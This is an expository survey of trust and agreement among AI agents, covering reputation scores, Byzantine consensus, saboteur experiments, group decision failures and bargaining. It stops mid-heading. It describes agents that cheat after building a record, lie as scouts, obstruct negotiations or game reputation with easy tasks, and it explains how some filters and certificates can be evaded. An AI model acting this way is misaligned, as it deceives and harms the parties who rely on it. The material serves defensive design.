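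Another option is to attract more sellers. Going from three sellers to eight raises the threshold for a stable cartel from 2/3 to 7/8, but only if the eight are independent. If three owners run all eight agents and split the profits equally, the threshold is still 2/3. A platform therefore has to count owners to know how competitive its market is, even if it hides their names from the other traders.

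## Estimating whom to trust

A buyer's agent choosing among several sellers can't rely on rules and penalties alone, because no safeguard catches every cheat. It also needs to estimate how each seller will behave, usually starting from the seller's record.

### From experience to a score

A seller that has kept its promise in its only sale has a success rate of 100%, but it would be unwise to trust it more than a seller that has kept its promise in 8 sales out of 10. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a score that accounts for the amount of evidence.

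Let *p* be the unknown probability that the seller keeps its next promise. Before any sales, assume that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of seeing *r* good and *s* bad sales is proportional to *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ, so by Bayes' rule this is also the shape of the curve that shows how likely each value of *p* is after those sales. The curve is called a beta distribution. The score is its average:

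score = ∫*p*ʳ⁺¹(1 − *p*)ˢ d*p* / ∫*p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ d*p*

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Since ∫*p*ᵃ(1 − *p*)ᵇ d*p* = *a*!*b*!/(*a* + *b* + 1)!, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

score = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The seller with 8 good and 2 bad sales scores 9/12 = 0.75. A single good sale gives 0.67, and no sales gives 0.5.

A seller with 80 good and 20 bad sales scores 0.79, only slightly more than 0.75, but the estimate is much more reliable. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) measures this reliability as confidence, the probability that the true *p* lies within a chosen distance of the score. For a distance of 0.1, confidence is about 58% after 10 sales and 99% after 100.

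Sellers' behavior can also change. A forgetting factor *γ* between 0 and 1 multiplies the old totals before each new observation is added, so recent sales count more. With *γ* = 0.9, the seller with 8 good and 2 bad sales scores 0.66 if the bad ones came last and 0.79 if they came first. The effect is larger for long records. After 25 good sales, a seller without a forgetting factor could cheat 25 buyers before its score fell to 0.5, whereas with *γ* = 0.9 its score would fall below 0.5 after it cheated seven.

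However, this limits how much evidence can build up. At *γ* = 0.9, the total can't exceed 10 observations, so even a perfect seller never scores above 11/12. At *γ* = 0, only the last sale counts, so the highest possible score is 2/3.

### Using reports from others

Most buyers have never dealt with a given seller, so they have to ask others. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) combines four kinds of evidence: the buyer's own experience, rules about relationships (such as trusting sellers with the same owner), reports from witnesses, and references that the seller collects from past customers and shows to the buyer. The references are easy to get, but a seller will show only its best ones.

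FIRE scores each kind of evidence from −1 to +1 and weights the score by its reliability, which rises with the number of ratings and falls when they disagree. If a buyer's own experience averages +0.2 with a reliability of 0.3, and witnesses average +0.8 with a reliability of 0.6, the combined score is (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8)/0.9 = +0.6, assuming both kinds matter equally to the buyer. In a simulated market with 100 service providers of varying quality, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more than agents using an older model that treated all ratings alike, though every agent in the test reported honestly.

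To allow for dishonest or careless reporters, Jøsang and Ismail discount each report by the reporter's own record. If the reporter has *g* good and *b* bad marks, its report of *r* good and *s* bad sales counts as only

2*gr* / ((*b* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*g*)

good sales, and the bad sales shrink by the same proportion. Suppose a reporter with 8 good marks and 2 bad ones vouches for 20 good sales. They count as about 3, which gives the seller a score of 0.80 instead of 0.95. If the reporter claimed a million good sales, they would still count as fewer than 4. A reporter with no record has no influence at all.

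A seller that always delivers may still lie about a rival, so marks for delivery don't show whether its reports are reliable. Teacy and colleagues judge reporters by how accurate their past opinions were. Their agents ask others only when they have too little confidence in their own experience, which limits their exposure to lies.

EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, applies the same idea to a whole network. Each agent divides its trust among the others according to how well they have served it. An agent's score is the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the agents that trust it. The calculation repeats until the scores settle. A fixed share of trust also goes to a few agents that everyone has reason to trust from the start.

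That fixed share protects against accounts that praise each other. Suppose A gives all its trust to B, and B gives 90% to A and 10% to C, because C once sold B something. C and D belong to one fraudster and give all their trust to each other. Without a fixed share, trust that reaches C never returns to A or B, so C and D eventually hold all of it. If 20% of all trust goes to A at every step, C and D end up with 15% between them. This protection works only if someone can choose well which agents receive the fixed share.

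### How to defeat a reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other and partly from earlier honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. The men had combined two kinds of attack, false reports and a good record built for one betrayal.

Some defences against false reports ignore opinions that differ from the majority's, but they fail when one person can create enough accounts to be the majority. Agents can instead learn over time who lies, but Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, note that one such method fails when there are too few witnesses. Missing reports also distort scores. If a seller has 80 good and 20 bad sales and half of the cheated buyers never report, its score is 0.88 instead of 0.79.

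A seller can escape a bad record by taking a new identity. A seller with 2 good and 8 bad sales scores 0.25, but it would score 0.5 under a new name. The market could give newcomers the lowest score, but honest newcomers would then struggle to find their first customers.

Agents can also choose what goes into their record. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single reputation score with a set of signed references for particular kinds of work. Jøsang and Ismail's system can also weight each rating by the value of the sale, so that a seller wouldn't qualify for expensive sales by completing many cheap ones honestly.

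Saving up a good record for one betrayal is harder to prevent, because the record is genuine. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that handles other people's money. A better and longer record brings in more business, which raises both the agent's honest income and the amount it could steal. Let *v* be the money it handles each month, *f* its fee, *θ* the share it could steal and *k* the cost of starting again under a new identity. Compared with one more honest month, and ignoring what honest work costs, stealing gains

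(*θ* − *f*)*v* − *k*

Suppose the agent earns a 3% fee on the money it handles, could steal 80% of that money, and would need $500 for a new identity. If it handles $1,000 a month, stealing gains it $270 after subtracting the $500 and that month's fee, which equals nine months of fees. At $10,000 a month, it gains $7,200, or 24 months of fees. The agent has more to lose as its reputation grows, but in this example the gain from stealing grows faster. It also wouldn't lose all its future fees, because it could soon earn some under the new name.

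This is a problem for what Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority, a common way to use reputation. Agents with low scores face spending caps and close oversight, while those with high scores work almost freely. Raising the cap also raises the reward for betrayal, so Gatta and colleagues add a deposit that grows with the money handled. If locking up a deposit costs the agent 1% a month, it would need to deposit about $7,300 to remove the whole one-month gain from betrayal at $10,000. That would cost an honest agent $73 out of its $300 fee. A smaller deposit is enough if the agent also cares about future income.

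### Trust based on values

Past behaviour is little help when an agent is new or faces an unfamiliar task. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) bases trust on agents' values instead. One agent's trust in another for a task is the number of relevant values they share minus the number of its values that conflict with the other's.

For example, a buyer wants a bicycle repaired and values safety, low cost, punctuality and reusing old parts. A workshop's agent values safety, low cost and fitting new parts. They share two values and conflict on one, so the buyer's trust in the agent is 2 − 1 = 1.

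If the workshop hands the paintwork to a painter, it has to consider the buyer's values as well as its own. A cautious workshop counts only the values that all three share, while a bold one also counts those the painter shares with only the buyer or only the workshop. Both methods subtract the painter's conflicts with either of them. If the painter values safety and punctuality, there are no conflicts, and the cautious score is 1 and the bold score is 2. The cautious method suits a job where the buyer can't easily undo a bad choice.

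Counting values gives a preference for old parts the same weight as safety, and it ignores whether the painter is competent. *A Computational Model of Trustworthiness* (Leeftink, Abbink Spaink and colleagues) addresses both problems. Its model checks whether an agent has enough knowledge, skill and resources for every part of a task. It also estimates how much the agent would compromise each of its own values to help someone else. For instance, a courier might give up some profit to deliver on time but refuse to drive dangerously.

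The main weakness is that an agent's values are hard to find out. Chhogyal and colleagues assume that programmers have written these values in explicitly. But a language model can state any values its owner chooses, and a fraudster's agent would claim to share the buyer's. Stated values are therefore best used to choose among agents that others have reason to believe, or for small first deals that produce a record.

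### Knowing whom to trust is not enough

A good estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this in negotiations about city projects. Five parties, including a company called SkyDrop, a couriers' guild and a privacy coalition, had to settle five issues with four options each, for 1,024 possible deals. Each party had private scores for the options and a minimum it would accept.

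A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's own. One party, which posed as an aviation safety body, secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each game had 7 to 10 deals that met the minimums of all four honest parties. Those parties could pass any of these deals without the obstructer, but only if all four voted for it.

The same parties played 20 games in a row, with up to 15 rounds in each. They didn't see transcripts of earlier games, so the only thing that carried over was a trust score for each of the others, which started at 0.5. The experimenters compared three ways of updating it:

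- **Beta reputation.** The model counted good events, such as a confirmed compromise, and bad ones, such as an unexplained change of position. Ordinary code then calculated the score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Each game added at most one unit of evidence, so 8 good events and 2 bad ones counted as 0.8 and 0.2.
- **Rubric.** The model rated each party on five measures: how often its rejection sank a deal that was one vote short, how much support its own proposals attracted, how often it rejected without broad support, how often its proposals failed by one vote, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.
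- **Free-form.** The model chose its own criteria. It mostly looked at consistency and willingness to compromise.

The main analysis covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast in its reasoning mode. The experimenters also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and a non-reasoning version of Grok. These models either reached agreement so often that trust could do little to raise the rate, or accepted many deals below their own minimum.

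By the fifth game, agents ranked the obstructer least trustworthy in at least 82.5% of assessments in the main setting, which had two hard bargainers among the honest parties. The best method depended on the model. Over all 20 games, free-form scoring identified the obstructer about 98% of the time with Gemini but 75–89% with Grok, while the rubric identified it about 75% of the time with Gemini and 96% with Grok. Beta reputation stayed between 89% and 96% for both, so it is the safest choice for an untested model.

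Despite this, the scores significantly raised the rate of agreement only when the agents were also told how to use them in proposals and votes. With those instructions, Grok gained 9 to 23 points over agents without scores. Gemini gained at most 16 and showed no significant gain in the main setting. The instructions didn't help when the scores were uninformative. When every score was fixed at 0.5, agreement was lower than with no scores in three of four comparisons, and random scores produced no significant change.

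Sarker and colleagues call the unused value the trust-agreement gap. It is the highest rate of agreement that a model could reach with its existing trust scores, under the best possible instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every instruction, but any instruction that works better gives a lower bound. The experimenters therefore took the scores that Grok had formed without instructions and gave them to a Grok that had them. These are the results with one hard bargainer:

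| Scoring method | Scores only | Same scores with instructions | Gap is at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 points |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 points |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 points |

With beta reputation, 64.5% of games failed without instructions. Better use of the same scores would have lowered that rate by 30.5 percentage points, avoiding nearly half of the failures. With two hard bargainers, the measured gap was only 3.5 to 8 points and was not statistically significant.

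In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores in the main setting, and up to 48% of Grok's, a deal that suited every honest party failed because one hard bargainer held out for more and voted no alongside the obstructer. If one of five parties always votes no, each of the other four can block any deal. The hard bargainer's private reasoning shows that it usually knew who the obstructer was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that this made its own vote decisive.

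Low scores also did some harm by making agents suspicious of good offers from parties they distrusted. With the rubric, most of Gemini's low-trust votes went to honest hard bargainers, not the obstructer. A tough negotiator can look much like a saboteur, so an agent that acts firmly on its scores will sometimes punish the wrong party.

Both models are small, fast versions, so the gap may be smaller for the strongest models. There was also only one obstructer, which kept the same name throughout.

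### One liar among four scouts

Sarker and colleagues asked their agents to judge the other parties after every game. In Anthropic's August 2026 test, one of four scouts lied at a fixed rate, and Claude models had to become suspicious without being asked. Mythos 5 did much better than the Sonnet models.

The experimenters compared each model's 10 to 15 decisions per run with those of two simple strategies. One trusted every report equally, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second strategy, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

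A beta score could give a weaker model the same protection. If two scouts contradict 4 of the liar's 10 reports, the liar scores 7/12 = 0.58, while a scout with 10 confirmed reports scores 0.92. But this liar was unusually easy to catch, because it lied at a steady rate and the other three were honest. A cleverer liar would tell the truth until the most important decision.

Simply making models more suspicious could backfire, because groups of agents already tend to ignore a member who alone holds the decisive evidence. Anthropic found that all the models it tested understand in principle that sources have their own incentives, but don't tend to act on this unless prompted. This agrees with the negotiation results, in which Grok had the right scores but needed instructions to use them.

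### When an agent can change overnight

All these methods assume that the agent with the record is the one that will act next. But an owner can replace the model behind an agent, rewrite its prompt or sell the account without changing the agent's name or score. The owner can also make a thousand copies of an agent with an excellent score, and if every copy inherits that score, each can betray someone once.

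Human businesses face a milder version of this problem. When a restaurant hires a new chef, its old reviews predict its food less well. They still give the owner a reason to choose a good chef, because the owner loses money if customers leave. Reputation can work the same way for AI agents if someone stands to lose from a bad record and can't abandon it.

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public record of feedback. But Gatta and colleagues point out that the identifier doesn't establish which person or company is behind the agent.

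Binding each agent to its principal with identity credentials would fix much of this. A seller that cheated under one name would carry that record to its next agent, and a thousand copies of an agent would share one record and one owner's deposit. Someone who bought an account would bring their own history instead of acquiring the previous owner's. Customers could also sue the principal, who would then risk more than a reputation score by betraying them.

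A record of the owner alone wouldn't show whether a new model is any good. An honest company can install one that negotiates badly or falls for scams, as Anthropic's models have done in business simulations. The record therefore needs to include the agent's version as well as its owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes an identity that combines the owner's liability with technical fingerprints of the model and its behaviour, which could help reveal changes the owner doesn't disclose.

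After a change, others could keep the old record but give it less weight, like a forgetting factor applied all at once. Suppose an agent has 80 good and 20 bad sales, and its owner replaces the model. If buyers give the old record a tenth of its weight, it counts as 8 good and 2 bad sales. The score falls only from 0.79 to 0.75, but confidence drops from 99% to 58%. A buyer who had trusted the old version with a $500 order could start the new one on $50 orders and raise the limit as the new version builds its own record.

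## Reaching one decision when some agents are faulty

Suppose seven agents, each representing a seller, have to choose one time for a courier to collect all the sellers' parcels. Any time will do as long as they all choose the same one, which makes this an easier problem than choosing between conflicting values. Even so, a single faulty agent can make agreement harder by telling some agents noon and others one o'clock.

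*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the three conditions that computer scientists set for such decisions. Agreement means that no two honest agents choose different times. Validity means that an honest agent proposed the chosen time. Termination means that every honest agent eventually chooses a time. Agents can easily meet some of these conditions by giving up another. For example, agents that never decide can't disagree, but they violate termination. Agents that always pick noon satisfy agreement and termination, but they violate validity if no honest agent proposed noon.

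### Why three agents can't cope with one traitor

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that *N* agents can tolerate *B* Byzantine ones only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, unless the agents can sign their messages.

Suppose an organiser sends a collection time to agents X and Y, which then tell each other what time they received. X received "noon", but Y reports receiving "one o'clock". Either the organiser is honest and Y is lying, or Y is honest and the organiser sent them different times. X can't tell which. Because X must follow an honest organiser, it has to choose noon in both cases. By the same reasoning, Y has to choose one o'clock whenever the organiser sends it that time. A lying organiser can therefore make two honest agents choose different times.

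A fourth agent, Z, solves the problem. X, Y and Z tell one another what they heard from the organiser, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If the organiser is honest, at most one of the others lies, so the two correct versions win. If the organiser is the traitor, the other three are honest and all see the same three versions, so they reach the same result. (If all three versions differ, they use a default time.)

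Three agents cannot cope with one traitor, and the limit for larger groups follows from this. If six agents could cope with two traitors, three agents could cope with one by each simulating two of the six. Lamport and colleagues also showed that agreeing on a time to within ten minutes requires just as many honest agents as agreeing on it exactly.

Signatures help because Y can show X the organiser's signed "one o'clock", which proves that the organiser sent two different times. The honest agents can then agree on what the organiser said despite any number of traitors. They still need a majority to outvote the traitors when combining everyone's proposals, and *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) puts the requirement at 2*B* + 1 agents. In either case, *B* only has to include agents that penalties can't deter, as in the mixed model of faulty and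 self-interested members.

### Language models that run out of time

These results show what a well-designed procedure can achieve, but language models don't necessarily follow one when left to talk among themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups of models to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a reason, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

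The agents ran on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without saboteurs succeeded:

| Runs without saboteurs | Valid agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Most failures were timeouts. Honest agents could agree after one exchange by all adopting the lowest starting number, but they had no such rule. Their instructions were to look at what most agents were proposing and help reach consensus. At the start almost every proposal is different, so there is no majority to join. One agent may move to the average, another to a neighbour's number, and a third may wait. Larger groups did worse, probably because more agents had to choose the same number at the same time.

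Merely mentioning that saboteurs might exist cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, and groups took about twice as long to agree. A likely reason is that, before voting to stop, agents had to judge whether the honest members had agreed. An agent that has heard about saboteurs may distrust the most popular number and so neither adopt it nor vote to stop.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four real saboteurs to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The groups succeeded even less often, and again they mostly ran out of time instead of agreeing on a bad number. The stopping rule made timeouts easy to cause. With four saboteurs, the eight honest agents are exactly the two-thirds of the group needed to stop, so if the saboteurs never vote to stop, all eight have to do so in the same round. Software can detect a timeout and fall back on a default, such as the courier's usual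 time, but a false agreement might go unnoticed until the courier has left.

### Trimming extreme proposals

One remedy is to discard extreme proposals before the agents see them. If there are at most *B* saboteurs, each agent's software removes the *B* lowest and *B* highest values it receives. Suppose the seven sellers' agents propose these times, in minutes past noon, and *B* is 2:

0, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 50

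The filter removes the two lowest proposals, 0 and 10, and the two highest, 15 and 50, which leaves 12, 13 and 14. If the saboteurs proposed 0 and 50, the filter also removes two honest proposals, 10 and 15, but this does no harm because the remaining proposals are close to them. The average after trimming is 13, while the average of all seven is 16.3, which is later than any honest agent proposed.

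Whatever the saboteurs propose, the surviving values lie within the range of the honest proposals. Two removed values are at least as high as any survivor. If a saboteur proposed the survivor, at most one of those two values also came from a saboteur, so the other is an honest proposal at least as high as the survivor. The same argument works at the lower end, where some honest proposal is at least as low as the survivor.

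In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), Anand and Pappas tested this filter with 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. In theory, 15 honest agents can cope with up to seven saboteurs. Without the filter, groups with six saboteurs failed in all 30 trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With the filter, groups agreed almost every time.

The filter also worked when the designers overestimated the number of saboteurs. When it trimmed six values from each end, groups agreed in all ten trials for each of zero, two and four saboteurs. Without a filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials, respectively. The improvement with no saboteurs suggests that the filter helps partly by giving honest agents a narrower range of numbers to choose from. However, these success rates aren't comparable with those in the previous experiment, because Anand and Pappas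 counted any shared number as a success, even if no honest agent had started with it.

The saboteurs also didn't know about the filter, and had orders to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. A cleverer saboteur would propose moderate values. Suppose the honest proposals are still 10, 12, 13, 14 and 15, and the two saboteurs both send 10 to one agent and 15 to another. After trimming, the first agent sees 10, 12 and 13, and the second sees 13, 14 and 15. If each takes the average, they still disagree, with one at 11.7 and the other at 14, and the filter has removed only honest values or copies of them.

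Repeating the process with a fixed averaging rule would bring the agents closer to agreement, but a language model may not apply the same rule every time. So when the decision is a number or a choice from a short list, it is better to have the models make the proposals and ordinary code run the agreement procedure.

### Do stronger models do better?

When all agents are honest, stronger models agree more reliably than weaker ones. In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), networks of 4 to 16 agents had to agree on either 0 or 1, an easier task than choosing among 51 numbers, and each agent could message only its neighbours. Groups running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash always agreed, while those running on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout agreed in 69% and 67% of cases. With 100 agents, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell to nearly zero.

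Grötschla and colleagues also found that agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including mistakes. That helps an honest group agree quickly but would also help a saboteur. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the number game with saboteurs on the strongest models of 2026, so nobody knows how far these failures persist.

There is some evidence for tasks with written answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts trimming to text, which has no highest or lowest values to discard. Each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number and only if they score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest.

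The reader does the scoring because a saboteur can claim any confidence it likes. Lee and colleagues tested this on 30 common-sense questions with four GPT-5 agents, two GPT-4o agents and one saboteur that always claimed full confidence, all able to message one another. With an earlier method that relied on self-reported confidence, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% after discussion. With scoring by the reader, it went from 83% to 82%, so the method prevented the damage but discussion didn't improve their accuracy.

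### When do two texts agree?

Two agents that write "collect everything at noon" and "the courier comes at 12" may mean the same plan, but a third that adds "unless it rains" has proposed a different one. Ruan and colleagues let designers set thresholds for how similar answers must be to count as the same and how long they must stay that way. The second threshold matters because majorities can change. In one of their examples, three agents answer a mathematical question with 17, 17 and 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13, so stopping at the first majority would have produced the wrong answer.

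One system stops once enough agents have settled on an answer, without waiting for the slowest. It was 1.2 to 20 times faster than the alternatives, with accuracy within 2.5%. But it assumes that faulty agents stop responding and never lie.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) adds a signed certificate for agents that may lie. If at most *B* agents are faulty, 2*B* + 1 signatures on a decision include at least *B* + 1 honest ones. Anyone can check the signatures later without repeating the discussion. Each round ends with a certificate for both the verdict and the reasoning behind it, a certificate for the verdict alone, or no decision.

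Certifying the reasoning was difficult because honest agents differed more in their wording than attackers needed to. The system converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts texts whose angle from a central text is within about 37°. A tenth of the honest texts were more than 57° from the centre of the honest group, while typical attacks, which kept the right verdict but corrupted the reasoning, were only 33° to 49° away. When set to wrongly reject 5% of honest texts, this method caught at most 8% of attacks, while a simple comparison of the words used caught 38% to 80%.

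Requiring a tighter output format reduced the variation among honest agents by a factor of 20. The decisive points of a plan therefore belong in fixed fields, as with structured offers.

Xu and Ounis also found a flaw in their own protocol. On one question, five of eight honest agents judged the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. Two saboteurs joined the three, making a 5–5 tie. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", and five signatures were enough with *B* = 2, so the protocol certified the honest minority's view. Requiring a one-vote lead fixes the tie. To guarantee that the honest agents' most common view wins, the lead must exceed *B*, which here means at least three votes. The winner then stays ahead even without the two saboteurs' votes.

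A valid certificate can also approve something harmful. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes the only usable backup. A classical protocol would ensure that every computer carries out the command, since it checks only that they all have the same one. The paper proposes that a group of different validators judge whether the command is safe before anything runs.

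### Groups that agree on the wrong answer

An honest group can also agree on the wrong answer when each member knows something the others don't. In the August 2026 tests, Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed the other option was better. Psychologists call this kind of setup a hidden profile.

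After a discussion, the agents voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so most groups did worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Models other than Claude have the same problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 such tasks. Groups averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that West City has hotels ready and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent alone knows that the river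 has almost reached the bridge to West City, and another alone knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these two facts rule out the bridge, though neither seems decisive by itself.

Larger groups did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Yet the models could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues compared ordinary discussion with two alternatives:

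| Accuracy | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Every agent must reveal all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |

In the last version, agents spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts each and giving a reason why the favourite might be wrong. Each agent sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Revealing everything works better, but it isn't always possible when agents serve different principals. For example, a buyer's agent shouldn't reveal the most its principal would pay.

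Appointing a dissenter is less reliable. On a smaller set of tasks, one adversarial agent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

### Debate and majority voting

When all the agents have the same facts, there is less reason for them to talk. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven tests. They compared several forms of debate with a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers:

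| Average accuracy | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, voting's advantage over debate comes from a single arithmetic test. On the other six tests, voting and the best debate both averaged about 73%. So debate used more computing power without a reliable benefit, though it wasn't always worse.

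Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents only count one another's answers. Suppose each agent's belief is a tally of 7 points for the right answer and 3 for wrong ones, so it answers correctly 70% of the time. It then sees five answers from agents like itself, of which 3.5 are right on average. This brings its average tally to 10.5 out of 15, which is still 70%. Individual agents may change their minds, but on average the group doesn't get closer to the truth.

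The outcome depends mainly on whether agents check arguments or just follow the majority. Debate should help if a correct argument is easier to verify than a wrong one is to believe. Ruan and colleagues saw signs of this. After exchanging answers, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 43% to 79% on a general knowledge test, though the stronger DeepSeek-R1 only improved from 62% to 63%.

Other experiments look more like majority voting. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models judged answers and then saw one another's verdicts. When they changed their minds, they moved towards the majority 96.3% of the time. Many of these changes also happened when judges simply took a second look, so the other judges mainly influenced the direction of the change. In *SLMJury* (2026), when three copies of the small model Qwen3-4B initially disagreed, the others talked a correct agent out of its answer in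 35% to 40% of cases. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that one repeated assertion could sway a model about as much as real agreement among several agents, so models may follow a majority that does not exist.

Voting before the discussion prevents this pressure, but it can't remove mistakes that the models share. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them is right 84% of the time. The gain shrinks when they make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of *N* agents that are right as

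*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *p* is each agent's chance of being right and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. By this measure, they are worth only *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

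A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a more favorable view of combining models, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Designers should therefore choose models that rarely get the same questions wrong, which can be measured on questions with known answers.

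A unanimous answer can also be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when all eight of a model's answers to a medical exam question agreed, the answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers it was tried on. Showing it evidence against its answer overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

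Because most unanimous answers are right, even this check can overturn more right answers than wrong ones. If 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, then at the lower rates the evidence would overturn about 19 wrong answers and 29 right ones. A changed answer is therefore a good reason to ask a doctor, but not a good enough reason to accept the new answer automatically.

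## Bargaining between agents with different interests

The sellers' agents that chose a courier's collection time only had to choose the same time. When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate a price, every dollar one side gains costs the other a dollar, but some prices are still better for both than no sale.

If a used bicycle is worth $80 to the buyer and $40 to the seller, they can agree on a price in between, a range negotiators call the zone of possible agreement. If the most a buyer will pay is less than the least a seller will take, no such range exists and there should be no deal, but agents sometimes make one anyway. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000. The agent bought it for $900, which was below the usual price but $400 over budget.

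### Dividing the gain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for picking one deal from the range. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their BATNAs. For a bicycle price of *p*, the product is

(80 − *p*)(*p* − 40)

The product of the two agents' gains is 10 × 30 = 300 at $70 and 20 × 20 = 400 at $60. No other price gives a higher product, so the Nash price is $60.

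Now suppose someone else offers the seller $50. The seller's BATNA rises from $40 to $50, the product becomes (80 − *p*)(*p* − 50), and the price that maximizes it rises to $65. In a simple sale like this, the Nash price is halfway between the two BATNAs, so each extra dollar in the seller's alternative adds 50 cents to the price. A seller's agent may therefore do more for its principal by looking for a second buyer than by haggling with the first.

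Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other deal may be better for one side without being worse for the other. Parties in identical positions must get identical gains. Changing the units in which one party measures its gain must not change the deal. Removing options other than the chosen one must not change the deal either.

The last condition is the most disputed. Suppose the buyer has only $65 in cash. The Nash price is still $60, because the buyer can still afford it. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The buyer could gain at most $40 (by paying $40) and the seller now only $25 (by getting $65), so the price falls to about $55. If agents followed this rule, a buyer's principal could get a lower price by setting a low spending limit, even one above the price the agents would have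 agreed on without it.

### Why patience is power

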